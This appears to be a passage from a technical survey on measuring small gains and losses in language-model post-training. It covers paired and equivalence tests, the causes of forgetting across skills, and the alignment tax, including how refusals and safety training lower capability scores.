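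It therefore makes sense to treat gains and losses differently. A team can correct for multiple tests when it claims improvements, but investigate any loss that is significant without the correction. If nothing has changed, twelve tests will produce only about 0.3 false losses on average, so checking each one is practical. The check should use new training runs and, if possible, new questions, because the team picked that benchmark based on the old results.

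Kaplan followed this approach when looking for unwanted changes in behaviour. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but two kinds showed clear shifts. Because Kaplan had picked those two based on the preliminary results, Kaplan wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from those questions.

### Why "no significant loss" does not show "no loss"

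A test can fail to detect a loss because there was none or because the test was too small. On HumanEval, if the original and post-trained models differ on whether they solve 10% of the problems, a real loss of three points would go undetected about three quarters of the time. If a team treats every such result as proof that nothing was lost, using smaller tests would make its models look safer.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, researchers start by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and they must produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual procedure combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. If each uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence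 interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Our team's margin is one point. Here are four possible results on non-target benchmarks, with the conventional test and the equivalence test side by side:

| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in points | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 420 | 400 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
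| 1,000 | 42 | 40 | −0.2 | −1.7 to +1.3 | No | Not shown |
| 164 | 7 | 6 | −0.6 | −4.2 to +3.0 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 327 | 273 | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, for example, the models disagree on 820 questions. The standard error is sqrt(820)/10,000, or 0.29 points, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −0.2. The second row has the same measured change but a tenth of the questions, so a loss of 1.5 points is still quite possible, and the team can't claim that the score held steady.

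The last row combines a significant loss with equivalence, which means the score almost certainly fell, but by less than the team had decided to tolerate. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports results of this kind. McNemar's test found a difference between the two languages for four models, but all twelve models that scored well enough to compare passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. The largest of the four differences was 4.8 points. A ten-point margin may be tight enough for checking that two translations are similarly difficult, but it would be useless for judging a dataset that adds one or two points.

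If the true change is zero, showing equivalence within one point with 80% power requires about 8.6 × d/δ² questions, where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and δ is the margin. At 10% disagreement, that is 8,600 questions. A team that only needs to rule out a one-point loss can run a one-sided test, which takes about 6,200. HumanEval is too small for either test with one answer per problem. Even if the models disagreed on only two of its 164 problems, one in each direction, the interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of zero.

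A claim that no benchmark fell by more than a point needs no correction for multiple tests, because every test has to pass. But each extra benchmark makes the claim harder to establish. With twelve independent tests that each have 80% power, a harmless dataset would pass all twelve only about 7% of the time. Each test would need about 98% power for the dataset to have an 80% chance of passing them all. Most teams will have to accept a wider margin, or make the claim for a few large benchmarks and say that the rest are uncertain.

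The team has to justify the margin on practical grounds and fix it before seeing the data. The translation paper chose three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fixed a margin of five points in advance and required intervals over both seeds and questions to fall inside it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also used five points, but elsewhere in the study it counted effects of five points or more as meaningful. The paper acknowledges that an effect right at the threshold could still pass the test.

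A researcher who chooses the equivalence margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this by reporting the smallest margin each result would have passed and treating it only as a bound on the effect's size. One of its repeat experiments excluded only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive. When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan similarly states how large a change could still be hidden. Any team can do this with a confidence interval, even if it never planned an equivalence test.

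Small losses can also add up across a series of changes. If a team added ten datasets one after another, and each passed the test despite causing a true loss of half a point, the final model would be five points worse. Comparing each new version only with the previous one will miss this, so a team should occasionally compare its current model with a much earlier one.

### The coding loss in Olmo 3

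In the ablations by Ettinger and colleagues, the HumanEval score fell from 35.4 to 25.0 with persona data. This drop is a good test of these methods because it is large but the benchmark is small.

The scores correspond to 58 and 41 problems out of 164. Without the results for each problem, only an unpaired test is possible. The standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, so the 10.4-point loss has a z-score of 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.04.

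That calculation assumes one answer per problem. The team sampled ten per problem for HumanEval+ in its final suite, but all eight scores in this experiment correspond to whole numbers of solved problems. With ten answers per problem, the chance of that would be less than one in a million, so the models almost certainly answered each problem once. Had they answered ten times, the same loss would have been stronger evidence, with a z-score of perhaps 2.8.

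A paired test would probably strengthen the result. The net loss is 17 problems, so McNemar's z-score is 17 divided by the square root of the number of disagreements, meaning problems that only one of the two models solved. The z-score could range from 1.7, if the models had solved entirely different problems, to 4.1, if the persona data had caused only losses. Wang's rule suggests about 35 disagreements, which gives a z-score of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004.

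But this is one of 63 comparisons, because the experiment tested seven changes to the data on nine benchmarks. If none of the changes had any effect, about three of the 63 would still be significant at the 5% level. Nobody had singled out this comparison in advance, so the strictest Holm threshold is 0.05/63, or 0.0008, which requires a z-score of about 3.4. The loss would meet that threshold only if the models disagreed on no more than 25 problems. Counting the disagreements in the saved answers could settle this without any new training.

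The team's other experiment provides some independent support. With a different base mix, instruction-following data lowered the HumanEval score by 14 problems, again about two standard errors. If we treat the first loss as a hypothesis and the second as a single test of it, we avoid most of the multiple-testing problem, although both experiments used the same 164 problems. Neither result accounts for seed noise. The evidence justifies retraining with several seeds and adding more coding tests, but it does not show that persona data harms programming skill.

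### When weaker evidence is enough

Many developers would object that they can't test this thoroughly. Jarmak recommends at least three runs per configuration but acknowledges that three runs cost about three times as much as one. Ettinger and colleagues found their reinforcement learning experiments so long and expensive that they could not test every choice of data and method. Instead, they tried datasets separately, watched the scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and combined the most promising ones. If they had used thousands of questions and several seeds for each choice, they could have tested far fewer ideas.

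The objection is sound for everyday decisions, because choosing between two options requires less evidence than proving that one is better. In the earlier case, where the true gain and the standard error are both one point, a test at the 5% level would find a significant gain only 17% of the time. A team that keeps whichever version scored higher would make the right choice 84% of the time. If including the dataset takes few resources and mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, keeping the higher-scoring version is better than waiting for significance.

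The same reasoning does not extend to a published claim, because the simple rule accepts half of all datasets that have no effect, and readers who rely on the claim won't see the other experiments. A team can therefore use the simple rule day to day and run a strict test before it publishes a claim or after it has accepted many small changes. The strict test only has to cover the combined change, which is usually larger and easier to detect than any one of its parts.

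Testing in stages can further reduce the number of questions a team needs to run. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for factors that influence models without appearing in their explanations, applies McNemar's test several times as data accumulate. Checking for p < 0.05 at each stage would produce more false alarms, so the paper uses a schedule that sets very strict thresholds early and keeps most of the 5% false-positive rate for the final stage. A team using such a schedule can stop early when a dataset has a large effect and run the full set of questions only for close cases.

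### What a report should state

Much of this depends on keeping the right records. *The Deterministic Horizon* had results for 5,000 questions in each condition, but it had not linked them across conditions. It could therefore run a paired test only on the averages of three runs, and its authors call the resulting equivalence claim merely suggestive. A report of a small gain should state:

- whether the claim is about a model or a recipe, and when the team chose the target benchmark, the smallest gain of interest and the margin for losses
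- the exact model versions, prompts, sampling settings, grading rules and number of answers per question
- the number of training runs per recipe and the score of every run, including those the team did not release
- the change on every benchmark, with its paired standard error or confidence interval, as well as the change in the average
- the number of questions that each model alone answered correctly, with the linked results for each question if possible
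- how many datasets and benchmarks the team tried, and any correction for multiple tests
- for every claim of "no loss", the largest loss that the data still allow

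## Why training on one skill changes others

A good test can show that a mathematics dataset lowered a coding score, but not why, and the fix depends on the cause. If the new data took the place of coding examples, the team can add some back. If the model now formats its code in a way that the grader can't parse, a sentence in the prompt specifying the format may be enough. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can act in the same training run.

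### Shared weights

A language model's skills share weights, so an update that improves its mathematics also changes weights it uses to write code and letters. A short calculation shows when such a change helps another skill and when it harms it.

Let θ stand for all the weights, and L_A and L_B for the training losses on skills A and B. The gradient g_A lists how quickly L_A rises as each weight increases, and g_B does the same for L_B. A training step on skill A moves the weights against its gradient, with a small step size η:

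θ_new = θ − η × g_A

For a small step, the change in L_B is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

change in L_B ≈ g_B · (θ_new − θ) = −η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. The step on A also lowers the training loss on B if the sum is positive, and raises it if the sum is negative.

Take a model with two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. Skill A consists of one question with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 3, but the model answers 2. If the training loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the inputs, or (−1, −1). A step of size 0.1 therefore raises both weights to 1.1. The effect on skill B depends on its question:

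| B's inputs | Model's answer before the step | Correct answer | g_A · g_B | Predicted change in training loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.050 | −0.045 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.050 | +0.055 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.005 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, both skills need a larger first weight, so training on A helps B. In the next row, B needs a smaller first weight, so training on A hurts B. In the bottom row, B uses both weights, but the effects of the two changes on B cancel out.

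The third row is the most relevant to post-training. The model already answers B correctly, so B's gradient is zero, and changing the weight can only make performance on B worse. The formula leaves out this harm because it ignores terms in η². The harm from one step is tiny but can build up over thousands of steps. Training on another skill can therefore improve a half-learned skill but can only harm one the model has fully mastered.

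In real training, the gradients change after every step, and common optimisers rescale each weight's gradient, which can reverse the sign of the effect. A lower training loss also doesn't guarantee a higher benchmark score.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) report some direct evidence of conflicting gradients in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies. When they began training it on a new task, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, and accuracy on the old task collapsed. Methods that use projection to remove the conflicting part of each update rely on the same formula.

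A single-step formula can't explain why transfer between skills is lopsided. The inner product is the same in either order, so a step on A should affect B exactly as much as an equal step on B affects A. But in *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised a small Qwen model's MATH500 score by about 20 points in every case, while the logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on their own data.

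Subject similarity is also a poor guide to which skills will get worse. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low Rank Example Associations* measures how much fine-tuning on each of many tasks disturbs each of many older examples. The damage was often close to the product of two numbers, one for how fragile the example is and one for how disruptive the task is, so the specific pairing usually mattered little. Predictions based on this pattern beat earlier methods that learned how similar the examples were in meaning.

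### Displacement

If the total amount of training is fixed, adding more mathematics leaves less training on other skills. This could explain several of the losses in the Olmo 3 experiments.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out an extreme case. Suppose a model gives an old kind of answer with probability β and a new kind with probability 1 − β. Imitating only new answers adds −log(1 − β) to the training loss, which is lowest when β is zero. With enough training, the old behaviour disappears, however well the model had learned it. If a share λ of the examples shows the old behaviour, this part of the training loss becomes:

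−λ log β − (1 − λ) log(1 − β)

This is lowest at β = λ, so a model trained with 5% old examples will give the old kind of answer 5% of the time.

The calculation leaves out the prompt. A real model's output depends on the prompt, so training can change how it answers equations without changing how it writes condolence letters. Displacement is more plausible for habits that apply to every request, such as length and layout, and for skills that the model is still learning.

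A more recent experiment found no sign of harm from displacement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems with 200 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained another copy for the same number of steps with 5,000 coding problems added, which reduced the share of mathematics to about nine tenths. The second model scored higher on mathematics, at 46.2 against 33.1 on AIME 2024 and 31.4 against 25.2 on AIME 2025. These results seem to come from one training run each, and the displacement was small, but the coding problems evidently did little harm to the model's mathematics performance.

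A team can separate displacement from direct harm with one extra training run. Suppose it replaces half of its general data with mathematics and the coding score falls. It can train a third model on the remaining half of the general data alone. If that model codes just as badly, the missing data explains the loss. If it codes better, the mathematics data caused some of the loss.

### Lost ability or changed defaults

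A model can also keep a skill but stop using it in the way a test requires. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

In one clear example, Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people. It answered nearly all the questions about the other half correctly, and 96% even when the retraining came after the model had finished training on the new people. The retraining contained none of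 the tested facts, so the model must still have had them.

Mathematics training can change defaults in a similar way. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on worked mathematics solutions and asked it to write a resignation email. The fine-tuned model wrote the email as if it were solving a mathematics problem. 158 tokens had changed rank relative to the original model, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". In a version trained with reinforcement learning, only 14 tokens changed rank.

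Fine-tuning can lower a score by more than lost ability can explain. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics solutions, both models fell to 0.0 on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no on whether an answer contains invented information. A model that guessed at random would get some of these right, so the grader most likely couldn't find a yes or no in the responses.

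Reinforcement learning caused milder versions of the problem. After training on mathematics, Qwen made a correct request to a software tool but then imitated the tool's reply and repeated the request, so the grader marked the answer wrong. Changed defaults don't explain every loss, though. In another case, the model answered in the right format but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines was older.

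Lost access can even partly return. Palit and colleagues trained a model on two groups of invented biographies, then on new people whose details overlapped with only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined.

The researchers reproduced this in a much simpler network and traced the collapse to shared weights. As in the two-weight example, training on each new fact shifted the network's outputs for the old ones in proportion to how much their inputs overlapped. The new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, so the shifts added up in the same direction for all the old facts. Subtracting this common shift restored the old facts almost completely. The slow decline came from smaller shifts specific to each fact, and continued training did not undo it. A team that tests only one checkpoint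 could mistake the temporary drop for permanent damage.

Several checks can help tell the two kinds of loss apart:

- **Ask for the behaviour directly.** *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 in 30 conversations where the user had not asked for advice. GPT-5 showed less restraint, but an explicit instruction not to advise unless asked largely restored it.
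- **Put a few worked examples in the prompt.** These show the model what the test wants. Harmon and colleagues' code-trained models appeared to lose much less knowledge when they had examples. The original model should get the same examples, since they may improve its score too.
- **Sample many answers.** After mathematics training, Gemma's first-try score on the planning puzzle BoxNet fell from 9.1 to 7.3, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 16% to 30%. This check is useless for multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing eventually succeeds.
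- **Retrain briefly.** *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to restore access. A model that never had the skill should get the same training, to make sure that the examples aren't simply teaching it.

A recovery is good evidence that the ability survived. A failure to recover is weaker evidence of loss, because another prompt might have worked.

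### Distance from the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning makes the training text more probable, even if the model would almost never have written it. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts (on-policy training), so it can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this keeps the model closer to its starting point and so protects its other skills.

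They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, with π₀ the original model and π the trained one, it is a sum over all possible answers y:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log( π₀(y) / π(y) )

The result is zero if the models are identical, and large if the trained model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues average this result over prompts from the new task.

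Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short style 40% of the time, correctly in a long style 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Ideally, rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the ratio between the two styles, giving 80% short and 20% long. Training the model to imitate a teacher that always answers correctly in the long style gives 100% long. Both trained models are always right, but the second no longer uses the short style, which was originally more common. With π and π₀ swapped, as in the researchers' proof, the first model's distance from the original is log 2, or about 0.7, and the second's is log 10, or about 2.3.

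*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that training a very simple classifier to imitate a teacher's style can change its earlier decisions, even if every training example is correct.

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, with dozens of settings for each. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

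The team tested the explanation more directly on a small image classifier, where the figure was 96%. They worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point and fine-tuned it on those. The classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the training method was not what mattered.

Another experiment tested whether models forget less with reinforcement learning because they also learn from wrong answers. On the science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as the full method. Training on other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

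If distance matters, restricting supervised fine-tuning should also help. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, stop a token from contributing to an update once its probability has risen more than 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. They trained two models on long mathematics solutions:

| Training | Qwen 7B: mathematics average | Qwen 7B: IFEval | Llama 8B: mathematics average | Llama 8B: IFEval |
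|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| Ordinary, with a KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Proximal | 47.0 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 |
| Proximal, after an ordinary warm-up | 48.2 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 33.1 |

The proximal method scored about one point lower in mathematics but avoided most of the damage to instruction following. The explicit KL penalty hardly helped, which counts against the theory unless the penalty was too weak. A warm-up with ordinary fine-tuning was enough to cause the full IFEval loss, although the warmed-up Llama model did nearly as well as the fully proximal one on MMLU-Pro. The early steps therefore seem to have damaged instruction following in particular.

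Later studies have challenged both the advantage of reinforcement learning and the role of KL divergence. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on five tasks in turn. Its average on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with a standard reinforcement learning method and to 44.9 with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but a 6.4-point loss is not negligible. The researchers argue that forgetting is caused by changes in the model's outputs on the old tasks, and that changes on the new task reliably predict forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar.

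Results from larger language models are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests the KL measure on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Higher KL divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six models, so neither result is firm.

Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training, but they studied released models, so their result doesn't rule out an advantage in controlled comparisons. Still, on-policy data can't be the only protection, because Thede and colleagues saw much less drift with DPO, which learns from fixed answers. DPO's frozen reference model could explain this, since the fixed-answer method that did badly in *RL's Razor* doesn't use one.

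### Does mathematics training help elsewhere?

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that many gains in mathematics did not carry over to other tasks. Gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning. To check whether the training method was the cause, the team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, reinforcement learning raised the score from 69.2 to 70.0, while fine-tuning lowered it to 42.3.

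Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data, using the same Qwen model and a Gemma model. The table shows scores before and after training:

| Benchmark | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
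| GPQA | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Both teams found that mathematics training helped Qwen with code, science and planning. On instruction following and HaluEval, one team found small gains and the other found losses of nearly seven points. Gemma improved little in mathematics and scored slightly lower on four of the other five tests. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly finds limited gains outside mathematics, and more damage from fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning.

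Some of the apparent transfer is probably better formatting. The two teams' ACPBench scores for the same untrained Qwen model differ by 44 points, and that difference must come from how they ran or graded the test. Most of the 55-point gain Huan and colleagues measured could therefore come from the model learning to answer in a form the grader accepts. The same could be true of the 20-point MATH500 gain in *When Domains Interact*, since logic puzzles teach little mathematics.

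The strategies a model uses before training also matter. Cheng and colleagues found that after training on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies Qwen used in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They suggest that training favours strategies that work in mathematics, which improves performance on tasks where those strategies also work and harms it on tasks where they don't. *Gym-V* (2026) similarly reports that the worst losses on visual tasks occurred when a strategy learned in one setting was wrong in another.

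### Office work and software repair

A surprising recent example of positive transfer comes from the data company Surge AI. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (August 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as working with spreadsheets, managing calendars and doing web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

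The trained model solved 77 of the 731 problems that the original had failed. The overall scores imply that it also failed about 35 that the original had solved. McNemar's test gives a z-score of about 4, so the net gain is very unlikely to be luck with the questions. But the team trained only one model, so another training run might have gained more or less.

Ritchie and colleagues think the office tasks taught the model better working habits, such as keeping track of the goal and checking results. The trained model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. These changes fit the explanation but don't prove it.

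The training began with 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so the Qwen model may have learned general habits of tool use from Kimi that had little to do with office work. The team also didn't test whether an equal amount of software training would have helped more than the office tasks. All four of its benchmarks involve agents or tools, so the team could have missed losses in areas such as chat or factual knowledge.

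### How well established each cause is

The best-supported explanation is that training changes a model's default behavior, because researchers have reversed losses in other skills by changing the prompt, retraining briefly or removing part of the training update. These experiments show that this change can cause losses, but they don't measure how much of the loss in a typical post-training run it explains.

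The gradient formula holds mathematically for small steps. The evidence that conflicting gradients cause large losses in performance comes mostly from experiments with invented biographies and simple networks, and nobody has used such conflicts to explain a drop on a particular benchmark in a model like Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. Displacement must occur when a model can't distinguish which behaviour a prompt calls for. In ordinary ablations, displacement remains a guess, because adding a dataset usually changes both what the model trains on and how often it trains on everything else.

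Controlled experiments support the claim that training on a model's own answers often causes less forgetting. Experiments support KL divergence as the explanation for this difference only in a small image classifier. In language models, the evidence is correlational, and the correlations do not hold on every dataset. The explanations for positive transfer are the least certain because no experiment has yet varied the supposed working habits or strategies while keeping the rest of the training the same.

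## The alignment tax

Post-training a model to follow instructions, write answers that people prefer, or refuse harmful requests can lower its scores on general capability tests. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax if the training is only for safety.

### Measuring the tax

The simplest definition, used in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), compares two scores on the same tests:

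alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after it

A negative tax is a gain, but *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. Noise in the measured scores then produces a small average tax even when training has no effect. If the measured change has a standard error of one point, the average tax is 0.4 points, whereas it would be zero if negative values were kept, because chance drops still count as a tax but no longer cancel out against chance gains.

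Refusals complicate both definitions, because most capability tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly, then:

score = (1 − r) × a

Suppose a model gets 80% of the chemistry questions it answers right, both before and after safety training, but its refusal rate rises from 2% to 10%. If refusals count as wrong, its score falls from 78.4 to 72.0, an alignment tax of 6.4 points, although it may know as much chemistry as before. Excluding refusals can also mislead, because a model that learns to refuse the hardest questions will look more accurate on the others. Reporting the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately is safer.

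### Early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a very light form of alignment imposed a tax on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each test question, and also trained models to behave as if those conversations were there.

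On two tests of short Python functions, the sample conversations lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the two largest. On Lambada, a test of predicting missing words, they lowered scores by a small amount that varied little with model size. Changing the layout of the questions affected Lambada scores far more than the conversations did. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier alignment training might cause larger losses.

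In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train it against a reward model of people's preferences. People preferred the final 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

But PPO alone lowered scores on several older tests. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows results for PPO combined with the remedy that InstructGPT uses.

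| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The first three scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer, and the other two are accuracies. The tax varies widely by test, from a loss of 18 points on SQuADv2 to a gain of 10 on RTE. The SQuADv2 loss is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the test has almost 12,000 questions and the two smaller models also lost 10 to 11 points on it.

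### Mixing in pretraining text

The remedy, called PPO-ptx, makes the model keep practising on its old pretraining data during reinforcement learning. It maximises:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's rating. The probabilities π and π_SFT come from the model in training and from the supervised model it started as. The last term contains z, a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Each update works as follows:

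1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model rates the answers.
2. The program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, with β set to 0.02.
3. It calculates the change in the weights that would raise this adjusted rating.
4. It calculates the change that would make a batch of pretraining text more probable, and multiplies it by γ, which is 27.8.
5. It adds the two changes together and updates the weights.

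Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. The added examples hardly affected how much people liked the answers.

Strengthening the drift penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. Raising β to 100 times its usual value in the smallest model did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty only covers answers to the training prompts, which contain little translation or reading comprehension, while pretraining text is highly varied.

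PPO-ptx also worked much better when the prompt contained worked examples, recovering about three quarters of the DROP loss. Without examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO and was still only 15.2 under PPO-ptx. DROP gives higher scores to answers worded like the short reference answer, and worked examples show the model that form. Part of the larger loss without examples could therefore come from a tendency to write fuller answers.

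The SQuADv2 and DROP results are also slightly biased toward PPO-ptx, because the team used those two tests to choose γ. Translation is a fairer test, and PPO-ptx also recovered about three quarters of the loss there.

### A cost for small models and a gain for large ones

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless, then averaged each model's scores on seven capability tests. Without worked examples in the prompt, training lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before training. Scores on HumanEval, the programming test, also fell for small models and rose for large ones, although the human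 feedback contained almost no code.

Large models probably improved because they better understood what a question asks for, since the gain disappeared when they were given worked examples. Bai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for code. They also note that people had given feedback mainly on answers from 52-billion-parameter models. The data therefore resembled the largest model's own writing, which may have made the training gentler for that model than for the small ones.

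InstructGPT's drop on SQuADv2 under PPO was greatest in the largest model. The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. Five of the seven tests that Bai and colleagues averaged are multiple-choice, whereas SQuADv2 and translation require the model to write an answer. TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer, was the only one of the seven on which their large models did not improve.

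### Safety training for reasoning models

Researchers found much larger losses when they gave safety training to models that reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had made it better at mathematics and science but more willing to answer harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on two datasets, each time for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain includes long reasoning before the safe answer. The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

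| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

SafeChain's measured effect on reasoning and safety depends on which starting model is the baseline. Compared with s1.1-32B, the model trained on SafeChain was safer but scored 7.1 points lower in reasoning on average. Compared with the original chat model, it scored 15.6 points higher in reasoning but gave harmful answers almost twice as often.

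The team also measured GPQA, a test of advanced science, on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered their scores by 15.2 and 14.6 points. In all three models, it erased the entire gain from reasoning training.

These drops exceed the noise. A 15-point drop on GPQA is about 30 of its 198 questions, or roughly four standard errors by Wang's rule for paired comparisons. Huang and colleagues report only one result per combination of model and dataset, but an unlucky training run probably doesn't explain three drops this large in three different models.

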